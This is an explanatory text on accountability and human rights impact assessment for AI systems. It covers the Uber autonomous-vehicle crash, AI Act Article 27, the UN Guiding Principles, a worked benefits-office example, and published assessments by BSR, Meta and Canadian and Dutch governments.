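Vasquez looked down for much of the journey while a television programme streamed on her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to it and had been looking at work messages on another device. The safety board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to deal with the complacency that automation produces.

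In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, but Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family.

Vasquez was partly responsible, since she had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, and an attentive driver might well have avoided the collision. But Uber had decided how the software would respond to a pedestrian, whether the backup brakes would work and whether she would have a colleague beside her. Researchers had known for decades that people struggle to stay alert in a job like hers. Elish's idea helps explain why a court punished Vasquez, who could not change any of those arrangements.

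The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, so the benefits office or its supplier would pay any fine for poor oversight, not the caseworker. But Articles 14 and 26 do not prevent the office from disciplining her. The Platform Work Directive does forbid platforms from punishing staff for overruling an automated decision.

A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a wrongly refused benefit. The Commission also proposed a directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025. A claimant can seek damages under the GDPR if the office broke that law, for example by passing off an automated refusal as a caseworker's decision. If the caseworker read the file properly and still missed the model's mistake,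 there may be no breach of Article 22, and the claimant would probably have to rely on an ordinary appeal.

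## How is a human rights impact assessment of an AI system done?

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is a structured study of how an activity or product may harm human rights and what to do about it. An assessor examines the benefits office's two AI systems rather than deciding individual claims. She asks what happens to a family when the office wrongly stops its payments, which families are most at risk, and whether the office should use a model to flag claims at all.

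### The UN Guiding Principles

Most versions of the method derive from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). John Ruggie, a special representative of the UN Secretary-General, developed the 31 principles over six years of research and consultation, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them that June. The principles create no new obligations in international law.

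Under the principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by businesses, and businesses have a responsibility to respect human rights. A business does this by avoiding harm to people's rights and addressing any harm it is involved in. The responsibility applies to companies of every size and goes beyond obeying local law. A business can't offset a failure to respect rights by doing good elsewhere, so the supplier of the flagging model could not make up for wrongful refusals by donating laptops to schools.

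The benefits office is part of the state, so it has binding obligations under human rights treaties, and these still apply when it buys a service from a company. Under Principle 5, it should make its expectations clear in the contract and make sure it can oversee the company's work.

How a company should respond to a harm depends on whether it caused the harm, contributed to it, or is linked to it only through a business relationship. If the office stops payments to someone entitled to them, the office causes the harm. The supplier contributes if it knew that the model handled irregular incomes badly and sold it without a warning. A company that rents computing power to the supplier would probably only be linked to the harm.

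A company that causes harm should stop and help put things right. One that contributes to harm should end its contribution, help with the remedy and use its leverage (its ability to change what others do). A company that is only linked to the harm should use any leverage it has, but it isn't responsible for providing the remedy itself. If it has no leverage and can't gain any, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account the harm that leaving might do.

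These distinctions also apply to the treatment of annotators. A developer whose labelling firm pays less than the minimum wage is linked to the underpayment through its contract. If the developer's price is too low for the firm to pay the minimum wage, the developer is arguably contributing to the underpayment and should help to compensate the annotators. Simply ending the contract could leave them worse off, as it did Sama's workers when Meta left.

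An HRIA is one part of a continuing process called human rights due diligence. A company assesses its effects on people's rights, acts on the findings, tracks whether the action works, and tells people outside the company what it has done. It should repeat the assessment before a launch or major change, when circumstances change, and from time to time even if nothing has changed. A new version of the flagging model would be a reason for the office to reassess. So would a sharp rise in rents, because someone who missed a payment would then be more likely to lose their home.

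### How it differs from other assessments

Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The organisation describes the processing, checks that it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and sets out how it will reduce them. Those risks can include discrimination or losing a benefit, so the assessment overlaps a good deal with a human rights impact assessment.

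But a data protection assessment starts from the use of personal data. Suppose the chatbot misstates a general rule to someone who has told it nothing about herself, and she decides not to apply. A data protection assessor could easily leave this out, but an HRIA should include it because it may deprive her of her right to social security.

A technical evaluation measures how a system behaves. As BSR explains in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025), evaluators usually define a harm, choose a way to measure it, obtain data and judge the result. They might find that the flagging model wrongly flags 3 per cent of self-employed claimants and 1 per cent of everyone else, which interviews could not have shown. The HRIA also examines how long a self-employed family goes without money after a wrong flag, and whether the family can get help in the meantime.

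Evaluators also measure only harms that somebody has already thought of. An assessor instead goes through every internationally recognised human right and asks how the system could affect it. BSR argues that this makes the assessor less likely to miss something than relying on a ready-made list of AI risks, which may reflect its author's background.

### From scope to follow-up

Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) advises companies and has carried out many of these assessments for technology firms, so it has an interest in promoting the method. In its guide for generative AI, BSR describes seven steps but is open about the method's limits and accepts that there is no single right way to do an assessment.

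The assessor first defines the scope, which might be a model, a product, one use of a product or a whole country. A narrow scope leads to more useful findings. The benefits office would learn very little from a finding that "AI may affect the right to social security". It could do much more with a finding that self-employed claimants may lose four weeks' rent because the model treats a varying income as a sign of concealment. The assessor also needs the cooperation of the people who will have to act on the findings, including the office's fraud team and the staff who control payments.

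The assessor then collects test results, complaints, research and information about how people will use the system, and interviews staff and outsiders. She must identify who could be harmed, paying particular attention to people at a disadvantage. BSR looks for people who face legal or social discrimination, people in circumstances that make life harder, such as poverty or disability, and people who need to stay hidden.

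The last group is easy to forget. A woman who has left a violent partner may move three times in a year. If the model treats frequent moves as suspicious, it is more likely to flag her claim, and she may be afraid to explain the moves to an investigator.

Next, the assessor goes through the list of rights. One event can affect several. A suspended payment affects the right to social security and the right to an adequate standard of living. If the family is evicted, the children may have to change schools, and their health may suffer. Harms can also build up. A family may find one wrong flag a nuisance but eventually stop claiming benefits if the model flags them every year.

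To judge how severe each impact is, the assessor considers three things:

- **Scale** is how serious the harm is for the people it affects.
- **Scope** is how many people it affects. (This is a different use of the word from the scope of the assessment.)
- **Remediability** is how far a remedy could return people to the position they were in before, or an equivalent one.

Repaying a missed benefit may fully remedy the harm to someone who had savings, but not to someone who has lost her flat. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the United Nations' guide to interpreting the principles, treats financial compensation as relevant only to the extent that it can restore people to their earlier situation.

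The assessor also estimates how likely or frequent each impact is, then recommends what to do and who should do it. In *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation*, BSR treats tracking the results as part of reducing the risk. Without tracking, the office would know that it had trained its caseworkers but not whether fewer families had lost their payments.

### Why severity comes before likelihood

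Ordinary risk assessment combines the consequences of an event with its probability, but the United Nations treats severity as "the predominant factor" in assessing risks to human rights. Assessors can sometimes use probability to help decide which potential harms to deal with first.

One reason is that the assessment concerns risks to people rather than to the organisation. An office might accept a rare error if it can absorb the cost, but the family that loses its home can't spread that loss across thousands of claims that went well. Another reason is that some harms get harder to repair with time. Under Principle 24, a business that can't address every impact at once should start with those that are most severe or that delay would make irreversible.

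Probabilities may also be little more than guesses when a system is new. BSR says it can be impossible to calculate the probability of a risk to human rights. A ranking that relies heavily on likelihood could put a severe harm near the bottom because nobody has seen it happen yet.

An assessment still has to consider likelihood, or an office could spend its whole budget on very unlikely disasters. BSR gives likelihood a fairly prominent place, using "salience" to describe severity and likelihood together. It also provides five-point scales for scope, seriousness, remediability and likelihood, which can be scored numerically. Simply adding up the scores can produce a perverse result, as it would for the benefits office.

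### Why the assessor has to ask the people affected

Principle 18 calls for meaningful consultation with people who may be affected. Staff usually know the rules and the software, but they may not know how a decision affects a claimant's life. A claimant could tell the assessor that her landlord starts eviction proceedings after one missed rent payment, or that she can't use the appeal form on her phone. Testing the model wouldn't reveal these facts, and either could change the severity of a wrongful suspension.

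Consultation can also correct the list of harms. For example, the office may worry that claimants will find the chatbot rude, while claimants fear that the fraud team will read their conversations. If the fraud team will, the assessor has a privacy problem to investigate. Even if the fear is unfounded, the office needs to tell claimants so, because people who are afraid of the chatbot may not ask about help they need.

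The assessor should talk directly to the people the system may affect and allow for barriers such as language. If she can't, the United Nations suggests consulting credible independent experts, including human rights defenders and others from civil society. For example, staff at a women's refuge could, without putting any resident at risk, explain why residents move so often. They would probably know less about self-employed taxi drivers, so the assessor needs more than one such source.

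None of this gives claimants control over the result. An office could hold several meetings, write down every objection and still launch the system unchanged. The assessor can make this harder by recording what people said, what the office changed because of it, and why it rejected the rest.

### Assessing the benefits office

Suppose the office has 10,000 claimants. Each year it wrongly suspends the payments of 60 of them after a flag, and some of those 60 lose their homes. About 9,200 claimants get at least one unhelpful reply from the chatbot, such as a link to a page they have already read, and then ask again or telephone. The chatbot confidently but wrongly tells another 200 that they don't qualify, and they give up a claim they could have made.

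The next table scores each impact from 1 to 5 using BSR's scales. A higher remediability score means the harm is harder to put right. The likelihood score is based on the chance that any one claimant is affected in a year.

| Impact | Scope | Scale | Remediability | Severity (sum of the three) | Likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful suspension | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Unhelpful reply | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
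| Wrong reply that ends a claim | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The wrongful suspension ranks above the unhelpful reply on severity, but adding likelihood reverses the order. An office that followed the total would therefore improve the chatbot's small talk before protecting people's ability to pay rent. This happens partly because the number of people counts twice, under both scope and likelihood. The office could instead score the likelihood that the harm will happen to anyone at all, which would give all three impacts a 5 and make the ranking depend on severity again.

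Severity scores alone should not decide the ranking, and BSR warns that numbers should not constrain professional judgement. If 100 people lost their homes while 10,000 had to repeat a question, a reasonable assessor would not treat the second harm as comparable because it affected more people. Here, the assessor would rank wrongful suspension first even if the scores were equal.

The wrong reply deserves almost the same priority. It gets the worst score for remediability because the office doesn't know who gave up and so can't pay them later. An assessor who had listed only "poor chatbot answers" would not have distinguished an irritating reply from one that makes someone lose a year's support.

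The assessor may also need to reassess the unhelpful replies. If they go mainly to people who write in Arabic or Polish, these claimants have worse access to a public service because of their language. This could be discrimination, so the assessor should score those replies as a separate impact.

### From the ranking to action

The most effective change might be for the office to keep paying claimants until it has finished its investigation and heard from them. A claimant flagged by mistake would still lose time and have to worry, though she could still pay her rent. But if 400 flagged claimants aren't entitled to their benefit and each receives another €700 during the investigation, the office pays out €280,000 that it may not recover. The assessor should put this figure in the report, since managers will certainly raise it.

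Human review is still necessary before payments stop. A caseworker should check the records behind the flag and contact the claimant. The caseworker should be free to clear the flag without harming her performance record. The assessor could also recommend requiring two caseworkers to agree before the office suspends a payment.

Suppose the system made 120 wrong flags and one caseworker caught half of them, leaving the 60 wrongful suspensions. If a second caseworker independently catches half of the rest, only 30 claimants wrongly lose their payments. If each caseworker also mistakenly clears 2 per cent of 400 correct flags, the number of people who keep a benefit they aren't entitled to rises from 8 to about 16. Adding the second caseworker would prevent 30 wrongful suspensions but allow about 8 more mistaken payments, which seems well worth it given the severity scores.

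Staff don't need to approve every chatbot reply in advance. To deal with unhelpful answers, the office mostly needs to give people an easy way to reach a person and regularly check sample conversations. To guard against wrong answers, it could stop the chatbot from telling anyone that they don't qualify, and pass those questions to a caseworker. It could also let people leave contact details so that it can correct mistakes later, which would make the harm easier to remedy. The office would then hold more personal data, so it should make this optional and delete the details after a set time.

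To follow up, the office could count wrongful suspensions by group each month and ask chatbot users whether they went on to apply. The United Nations also recommends complaints procedures that people know about, trust and can use. Patterns in complaints could reveal a fault that no caseworker had noticed.

The assessor should also ask what the model adds. The office might find almost as many mistaken payments by writing to all claimants once a year to confirm their income. If so, it would be hard to justify wrongly suspending even 30 people's payments to use the model. The Guiding Principles give an assessor no veto, so somebody else has to act on her advice. BSR suggests internal committees with the power to decide whether a project goes ahead.

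Full assessments take time. BSR recommends reserving them for new technologies, major decisions and high-risk uses, and screening everything else with a shorter set of questions. It also acknowledges that an approach based on individual rights may miss wider effects on society.

### Article 27 of the AI Act

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out part of this method as a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Public bodies and private companies that provide public services must do one for most of the high-risk systems in Annex III that they deploy, but not for systems used in critical infrastructure. Other deployers must do one if they use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life or health insurance. The benefits office would therefore have to do a FRIA for its flagging model. The chatbot might fall outside the rule if it only answered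 general questions.

According to the text in RGPD's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, the deployer must describe:

- the processes in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account information from the provider
- how it will carry out human oversight under the provider's instructions
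- what it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints procedures

The deployer has to complete the assessment before first using the system. It can rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the provider, and must update the information if it goes out of date. It also has to report the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. Article 27 doesn't require the authority's approval before launch. Deployers may be exempt from reporting the results when an authority has allowed a system onto the market under an emergency procedure.

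This is narrower than BSR's method. The article does not expressly require the office to consult claimants or rank harms by severity, and it requires a description of human oversight but no evidence that the oversight works. The office could truthfully write that a caseworker reviews every flag, even if she missed most of the wrong ones.

The European Commission's AI Office must develop a template questionnaire, which deployers must submit when they notify the authority. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, sets out elements that a model template could contain, but this academic proposal has no official status.

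The rules on overlap with data protection assessments have also become more flexible. The wording in Mishcon's *Article 27* requires the FRIA to "complement" the data protection assessment where the two overlap. The text that RGPD reproduces instead lets a deployer refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them into the FRIA. This saves the office from writing the same description twice, but staff might paste in the section on personal data and overlook people whom the chatbot discourages from applying.

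The postponement to 2 December 2027 covers Article 27 too, because the article concerns systems listed in Annex III.

### The Council of Europe's HUDERIA

HUDERIA is a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, developed it to support its treaty on AI. The Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted it in November 2024. It is guidance, and countries that join the treaty can use other methods.

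The assessment has four parts. Assessors first analyze the risks based on the system's context, including whether AI is a suitable answer to the problem. Second, they involve the people affected. Third, they examine the risks in more detail, considering their scale, scope, reversibility and probability. Finally, they draw up a plan to reduce the risks and provide remedies. They repeat the work as the system or its setting changes.

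HUDERIA is closer to the UN approach than Article 27 is, because it includes consultation and severity. It also extends beyond harm to individuals. If the benefits office could not explain its flags to a court, an assessor using it could treat that as a problem for the rule of law as well as for the claimant. Its weakness is that the benefits office could ignore it unless national law required something similar.

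### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal government links the assessment directly to human involvement. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, federal departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they put an automated decision system into use. It covers the system's design, the kind of decision, the data and the people affected. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four levels.

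| Level | Share of the maximum score | Typical effects of a decision | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Reversible and brief | The system may decide without a person |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible and short-term | The system may decide without a person |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and continuing | A person must make the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and permanent | A person must make the final decision |

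The directive would not apply to a city office, but a federal department with a similar flagging model might well be placed at level III, since an eviction is hard to reverse. The department would then know before launch that a caseworker had to make the final decision. Article 27 has no similar rule that ties the level of review to the seriousness of the harm.

The score can also hide a trade-off between human decisions and other safeguards. Departments earn points for measures that reduce risk, such as consultation and testing. If they earn at least 80 per cent of the available points, the government deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. A system at 55 per cent would drop from level III to level II, and the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision. That may be reasonable if the measures prevent wrongful suspensions, but if they are mostly paperwork, claimants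 lose a safeguard and get little in return.

### The whole scheme and the single claim

An HRIA can lead an office to abandon the flagging model, remove frequent changes of address from its data, or keep paying people during an investigation. A caseworker usually can't do any of those things. She can clear the flag on the claim of the woman who left a violent partner, but the model will flag the next woman in the same position.

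The assessor will never see most of the claims. She may predict that 30 people will wrongly lose their payments next year, but she can't name them or stop a suspension on the day it happens. Assessment and casework can support each other if caseworkers record why they clear flags. If 40 of those notes mention a recent move, the next assessor has a good reason to ask whether the model should consider addresses.

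## Do human rights impact assessments change what is deployed?

An assessor could describe every serious danger in the benefits office's flagging model without preventing a single family's benefits from being wrongly suspended. To judge whether her work made a difference, we need to know what the office had planned, what she recommended, what the office then changed, and whether outsiders can check this.

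The original plan is often the hardest of these to find. If the office says the assessment led it to keep paying claimants during investigations, that may be true, or managers may have decided to do so months earlier. A dated plan would help show which, but the office has little reason to publish one. Changes also have to last, since managers can add a safeguard before launch and drop it once the fraud team complains.

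### Google's celebrity recognition service

On 30 October 2019, Google launched a service that lets media companies find famous people in their videos. A broadcaster could use it to locate every scene with a particular actor. A government could also press the broadcaster to find and remove footage of a politically active actor. *Google's Human Rights by Design* (Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee, 2019) explains that Google commissioned BSR to assess the service's human rights risks. BSR worked with the product team during development, when changes are usually easiest to make.

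BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), a four-page summary, gives Google's response to several recommendations.

| What BSR recommended | What Google said it intended to do |
|---|---|
| Limit the material customers can search | Allow only professionally filmed material that the customer owns or has consent to use |
| Define "celebrity" narrowly | Include only people whose main profession involves voluntarily attracting public attention |
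| Let celebrities opt out | Remove people from its database on request |
| Decide which customers may buy the service | Approve only media, entertainment and sports companies with a permitted use |

9to5Google reported that, at launch, celebrities could opt out and customers could not add people to the database. The ban on adding people is important because a customer could otherwise upload photographs of protesters and search for them. Google Cloud said that BSR's input "played an essential role" in shaping the service and its policies.

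This is fairly good evidence that an assessment influenced a product before it went on sale. But without seeing Google's earlier design, we can't tell which limits the company would have adopted anyway. Both Google and BSR had an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success. BSR wrote its summary at launch, so it could report only what Google intended, and it acknowledged that Google had limited insight into how customers would use the service.

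BSR warned that a celebrity recognition product might identify people of some races more accurately than others, but its assessment did not examine data on how well Google's service performed. Those data went through a separate review, so the summary does not show whether Google's service had this fault.

BSR also pointed out that if Google refuses a customer, a less scrupulous competitor may sell that customer a similar product. An assessment of a single company cannot prevent this, so BSR recommended that the industry discuss common standards.

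### Facebook in Myanmar

BSR assessed Facebook in Myanmar after people had used the platform to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and the army had driven more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. The army's campaign of killing and burning began in August 2017. About 20 million of Myanmar's 50 million people used Facebook, according to Global Network Initiative's *GNI Welcomes Facebook’s Publication of its Human Rights Impact Assessment in Myanmar* (2018).

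BSR did the assessment between May and September 2018 (BSR, *Human Rights Impact Assessment*, 2018). Facebook paid for it and published the full report that November. Warofka (2018), writing for Facebook in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, said the company agreed with BSR's finding that it had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. By the time he wrote this, Facebook had improved its detection of hate speech and hired human rights specialists.

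BSR can't take sole credit for those changes. Warofka said Facebook had invested heavily throughout 2018 and that BSR acknowledged Facebook was now taking the right corrective action, so the company must have started at least some of this work before BSR finished. Facebook was also under pressure from a United Nations fact-finding mission that had examined its role in the atrocities. BSR's work may have led Facebook to make the changes faster or better, but the public record doesn't show by how much.

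Some critics thought BSR's report was too gentle. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) calls it "anodyne" and argues that it does not read like the admission of guilt that news outlets had described. Facebook had published the whole report, so readers could judge for themselves.

An assessment after the event can still be useful if it helps victims obtain a remedy or prevents the harm from happening again. Facebook (2018) later updated its announcement to say that it had begun giving United Nations investigators data it had preserved in 2018. The data might help convict people responsible for the violence, but it could not restore what the Rohingya had lost. This is why the Guiding Principles call for an assessment before a business enters a new market or launches a product.

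### Meta in India

Facebook commissioned an assessment of its role in India in 2019, after campaigners accused it of letting people spread hatred and incite violence there. The law firm Foley Hoag interviewed 40 campaigners, academics and journalists. By January 2022, the company, by then called Meta, had still not published any results. JURIST's *Civil society questions Facebook for delaying India human rights impact assessment report* (2022) cites a Wall Street Journal report that campaigners feared the company was narrowing the assessment by making technical objections and demanding more data.

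In July 2022, Meta published a four-page summary. It disclosed that Foley Hoag had made recommendations but not what they were, according to an article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Meta told Human Rights Watch (2022) that it had no plans to publish anything more.

Even the few findings in the summary left open whether Meta had contributed to harm. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta Platforms In India Found Exposed To Human Rights Risks* quotes Meta's description of the main risks, including incitement to violence, as "caused by third parties". The wording matters because the Guiding Principles set greater responsibilities for a company that contributed to a harm than for one that is only linked to it. Whether Meta contributed depends partly on which posts it removed and which its algorithms promoted.

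Campaigners had alleged that Meta's moderation favoured India's ruling party to protect its business there. Meta's summary, which TIME quotes, states that Foley Hoag "did not assess or reach conclusions about whether such bias existed". Amnesty International's *The Human Rights Report makes no mention of the root cause* (2022) objects that Meta also left its algorithms out of the wider human rights report that contained the summary. The public therefore learned little about Meta's own decisions.

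A Meta spokesperson told TIME that the company had to balance publication against "legitimate security concerns". The spokesperson said Meta disagreed with some findings, but that such reports helped it identify and deal with the most important problems. The security concern is reasonable, because somebody who criticised a powerful politician in an interview could face reprisals if readers recognised them. But ARTICLE 19's *Meta* suggests publishing the report with sensitive passages removed, and writing future assessments so that companies can publish them in full. It is hard to see why security would require Meta to withhold every recommendation, since advice to hire more moderators who speak a particular language, for instance, need not identify anyone.

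Secrecy also affects the people who gave evidence. In Access Now's *Meta Human Rights*, one of the group's directors says that withholding the findings showed contempt for those who took part. Campaigners who never learn whether an assessor understood them have less reason to help the next one. The assessment may have led to useful changes inside Meta, but nobody outside the company can check whether it did.

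### Fifteen Dutch pilots

Governments have also tried assessments on their own algorithms. Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024), in *FRAIA in action*, report on 15 pilots of the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) in the Netherlands. Utrecht University developed this method for the Dutch government in 2021, before the EU adopted the AI Act, and it is separate from the assessment that the Act's Article 27 requires. In most pilots, a moderator led staff with legal, technical and other expertise through a list of questions for about five hours, usually spread over two or three days.

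The participants included the tax authority, a military police force and several municipalities. Many liked the process, including some who had been sceptical. They learned why colleagues had made particular choices, and one said the sessions had revealed problems the organisation needed to act on, some of them outside the project. In some cases, teams found no threat to a fundamental right but did find ethical problems serious enough to raise with the people responsible for the algorithm.

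It is much less clear what officials changed. The organisations kept their completed assessments, and Utrecht University in principle had no access to them. Straatman and colleagues also anonymised the feedback, so readers can't trace a change to a particular algorithm. Some organisations had not decided beforehand who would receive the assessment or which decision it would inform.

Almost all the organisations assessed an algorithm they had already developed or put into use. By then, staff may have spent months on the software and other departments may depend on it. An official who finds that the algorithm isn't necessary has to argue for abandoning something that appears to work, which is much harder than questioning a proposal.

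The format also limited what participants could discover. Straatman and colleagues say participants often had only enough time to discuss data quality and performance in the abstract. Some organisations asked what a citizens' panel would add, though one could have supplied practical details that officials tend to miss.

The pilots probably give a favourable picture of Dutch practice, because organisations volunteered and chose their own cases. Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that this made very risky or controversial algorithms less likely to appear. In *Human rights in AI impact assessment*, Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab interviewed 15 people who worked on AI in Dutch public institutions. Most of the 11 projects they examined outside their main case studies had no official or clear process for assessing the system's impact. This sample is also small, but it suggests that many organisations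 were not yet doing assessments at all.

### What Canada publishes

Canada's federal departments have less freedom to keep their assessments private. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), 2023 amendments require them to publish the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and the findings of a peer review before they launch a system at level II or above. If departments comply, this is a considerable improvement on a four-page summary.

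In April 2024, five years after the directive took effect, Western News (2024) reported that departments had published only 18 assessments. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of the published assessments were for systems used by one department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada.

We can't turn the 18 assessments into a compliance rate without knowing how many systems needed one. In November 2025, the government released a register of 409 AI systems in 42 federal bodies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use. The register covers much more than automated decisions about people, so dividing 18 by 409 would make compliance look worse than it was. The register would be more useful if each entry stated whether the system needed an assessment and linked to it. *SCITUS*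 (2026) gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply with the directive, so a count made after that date would be a fairer test.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways to reduce it. The quality of the assessments seems to depend on who answers them. Canadian officials told the World Privacy Forum that early assessments often came from IT departments, and that quality improved when lawyers and subject specialists took part.

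Even a published assessment may not answer the questions of the people it concerns. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, studied a Canadian system that sorts visitor visa applications by risk. They compared the government's assessment and peer review with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official documents emphasised transparency, safeguards and limited effects. Applicants still could not see how officials reached decisions, so they compared their cases and guessed at the reasons.

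Das and colleagues also argue that the assessment did not adequately capture the effects of waiting, or how applicants from different countries experience the same procedure. A delay of several weeks might look minor in a questionnaire but cause someone to miss a parent's funeral. People who post on Reddit are not a representative sample, and they may not know whether the sorting system or something else caused their delay, so their accounts are better evidence of what the assessment failed to explain than of harm the system caused.

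Publishing an assessment also doesn't prove that anyone improved the system. The directive does force some changes, because a high enough score requires a person to make the final decision. To show that an assessment led to other changes, a department would have to publish its original proposal, the problems its staff found and the changes they made in response.

These difficulties also arise outside AI. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of research on many kinds of assessment, found that governments carry out many assessments, but that these are often limited or missing for the policies that need them most. The review also warns that much of the research is old and that academics tend to criticise assessments more than praise them.

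### Would a better assessment solve the problem?

Some of these failures come from ignoring the method. The Guiding Principles call for meaningful consultation and for enough disclosure that outsiders can judge how a business responded to a harm. Meta's summary of the India assessment discloses far less than that. An organisation could correct such faults without a new kind of assessment.

San José in California tried to involve people earlier. The city was testing software that recognised objects in street images, including potholes, tents and vehicles that people lived in. According to Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the city's privacy staff worked with researchers on a process that would let community groups respond to the pilot and influence its scope. Residents who live in their cars have a much better chance of being heard during a pilot than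 after the city has signed a long contract.

Other weaknesses would remain even if everyone followed the method. In corporate assessments, the company being assessed usually chooses and pays the assessor. BSR kept editorial control over its reports on Google's service and on Myanmar, which protected what it wrote. But editorial control doesn't let an assessor examine questions that the contract excludes. An assessor who asks too many unwelcome questions may also lose the next contract.

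Outsiders can't study an unreleased product without the company's cooperation. Google's product team could discuss its plans with BSR because Google had invited BSR in. A company could still let affected groups comment on the assessment's terms before work starts, and publish those terms with the results. Readers would then at least know which questions the company had ruled out.

The method also doesn't oblige anyone to follow the advice. Giving the assessor a veto would be an odd solution for the benefits office, because voters can't remove a consultant who cancels a public programme. ECNL, which works on law for non-profit organisations, and the Danish Institute for Human Rights propose something more modest, a model for fundamental rights assessments that includes a decision on deployment and a public report. If the office had to explain publicly why it was launching the flagging model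 against the assessor's advice, councillors and claimants could challenge its reasons.

A different objection is that general-purpose models have too many uses for anyone to assess. BSR could analyse Google's celebrity service in some detail because Google restricted who could buy it, which videos they could search and which people were in the database. The developer of a general chatbot can't limit its product so narrowly without losing much of its appeal. People will use the same chatbot to draft letters, ask about medicines and find out whether they qualify for housing benefit.

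BSR's 2025 guidance on generative AI gives a partial answer by suggesting assessments of one product, use or country at a time. The developer could examine features that affect nearly every user, such as whether the chatbot remembers private conversations or flatters people. The benefits office could examine what happens when the chatbot gives a claimant wrong advice. This division is sensible, but the office depends on the developer for information, and each may assume that the other has dealt with a problem. Both might also miss harms that build up across many uses.

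The guidance is also not evidence that an assessment has changed a generative AI product. BSR's work on celebrity recognition concerned a much narrower technology, and the Facebook assessments concerned social media platforms. Both are useful evidence about companies' incentives, but weaker evidence about how well an assessor can predict the effects of a chatbot or an AI agent.

### Do assessments reach annotators?

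BSR's summary of the Google assessment covers celebrities, children and viewers of media content, but not the people who collected or labelled images for the service. An assessor who starts with what a finished product does will tend to overlook annotators, since they may have left the project before launch.

Under the Guiding Principles, a company may not ignore annotators, because its responsibility extends to harms linked to its suppliers. An assessor who begins with how the company obtained its training data should ask who did the work, what they earned, whether they waited without pay and what disturbing material they saw. She should speak to annotators whom their employer has not picked, without exposing them to punishment for breaching a confidentiality agreement.

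Article 27 of the AI Act does little for the people who label data. It requires a deployer to describe the people its use of the system may affect, so a benefits office would describe claimants. The office may not know which companies labelled the data.

Guidance on buying annotation services addresses the problem more directly. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation whose members include technology companies and campaign groups, advises developers to pay annotators at least a local living wage and to run a small pilot before starting a project. A pilot would show whether five minutes is enough to check an answer. But the guidance is voluntary, so a developer can ignore it and choose a cheaper supplier.

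The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive could make some of this a legal duty. It requires very large companies to look for harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations and among their suppliers, and to prevent or end it. The rights it protects include an adequate living wage for employees and an adequate income for self-employed workers, so the directive could cover both annotators who work through platforms and those employed in an office in Nairobi.

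EU lawmakers narrowed the directive in early 2026, before any company had to comply. It now covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and a worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. It also covers non-EU companies whose turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to put the directive into national law, and companies must comply from July 2029.

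Google, Meta and Microsoft are easily large enough, but many smaller AI developers and annotation companies are not. A large client could still pass some of its obligations on to them by contract. Lawmakers also removed the EU-wide rule on civil liability, so an annotator seeking compensation from a developer would have to rely on national law.

Companies covered by the directive may first address the harms that are most severe and most likely. A developer could reasonably decide to address dangerous conditions in the mines that supply metals for its computer chips before annotators' unpaid waiting time. If it never addresses the waiting time, the annotators will gain nothing from the assessment.
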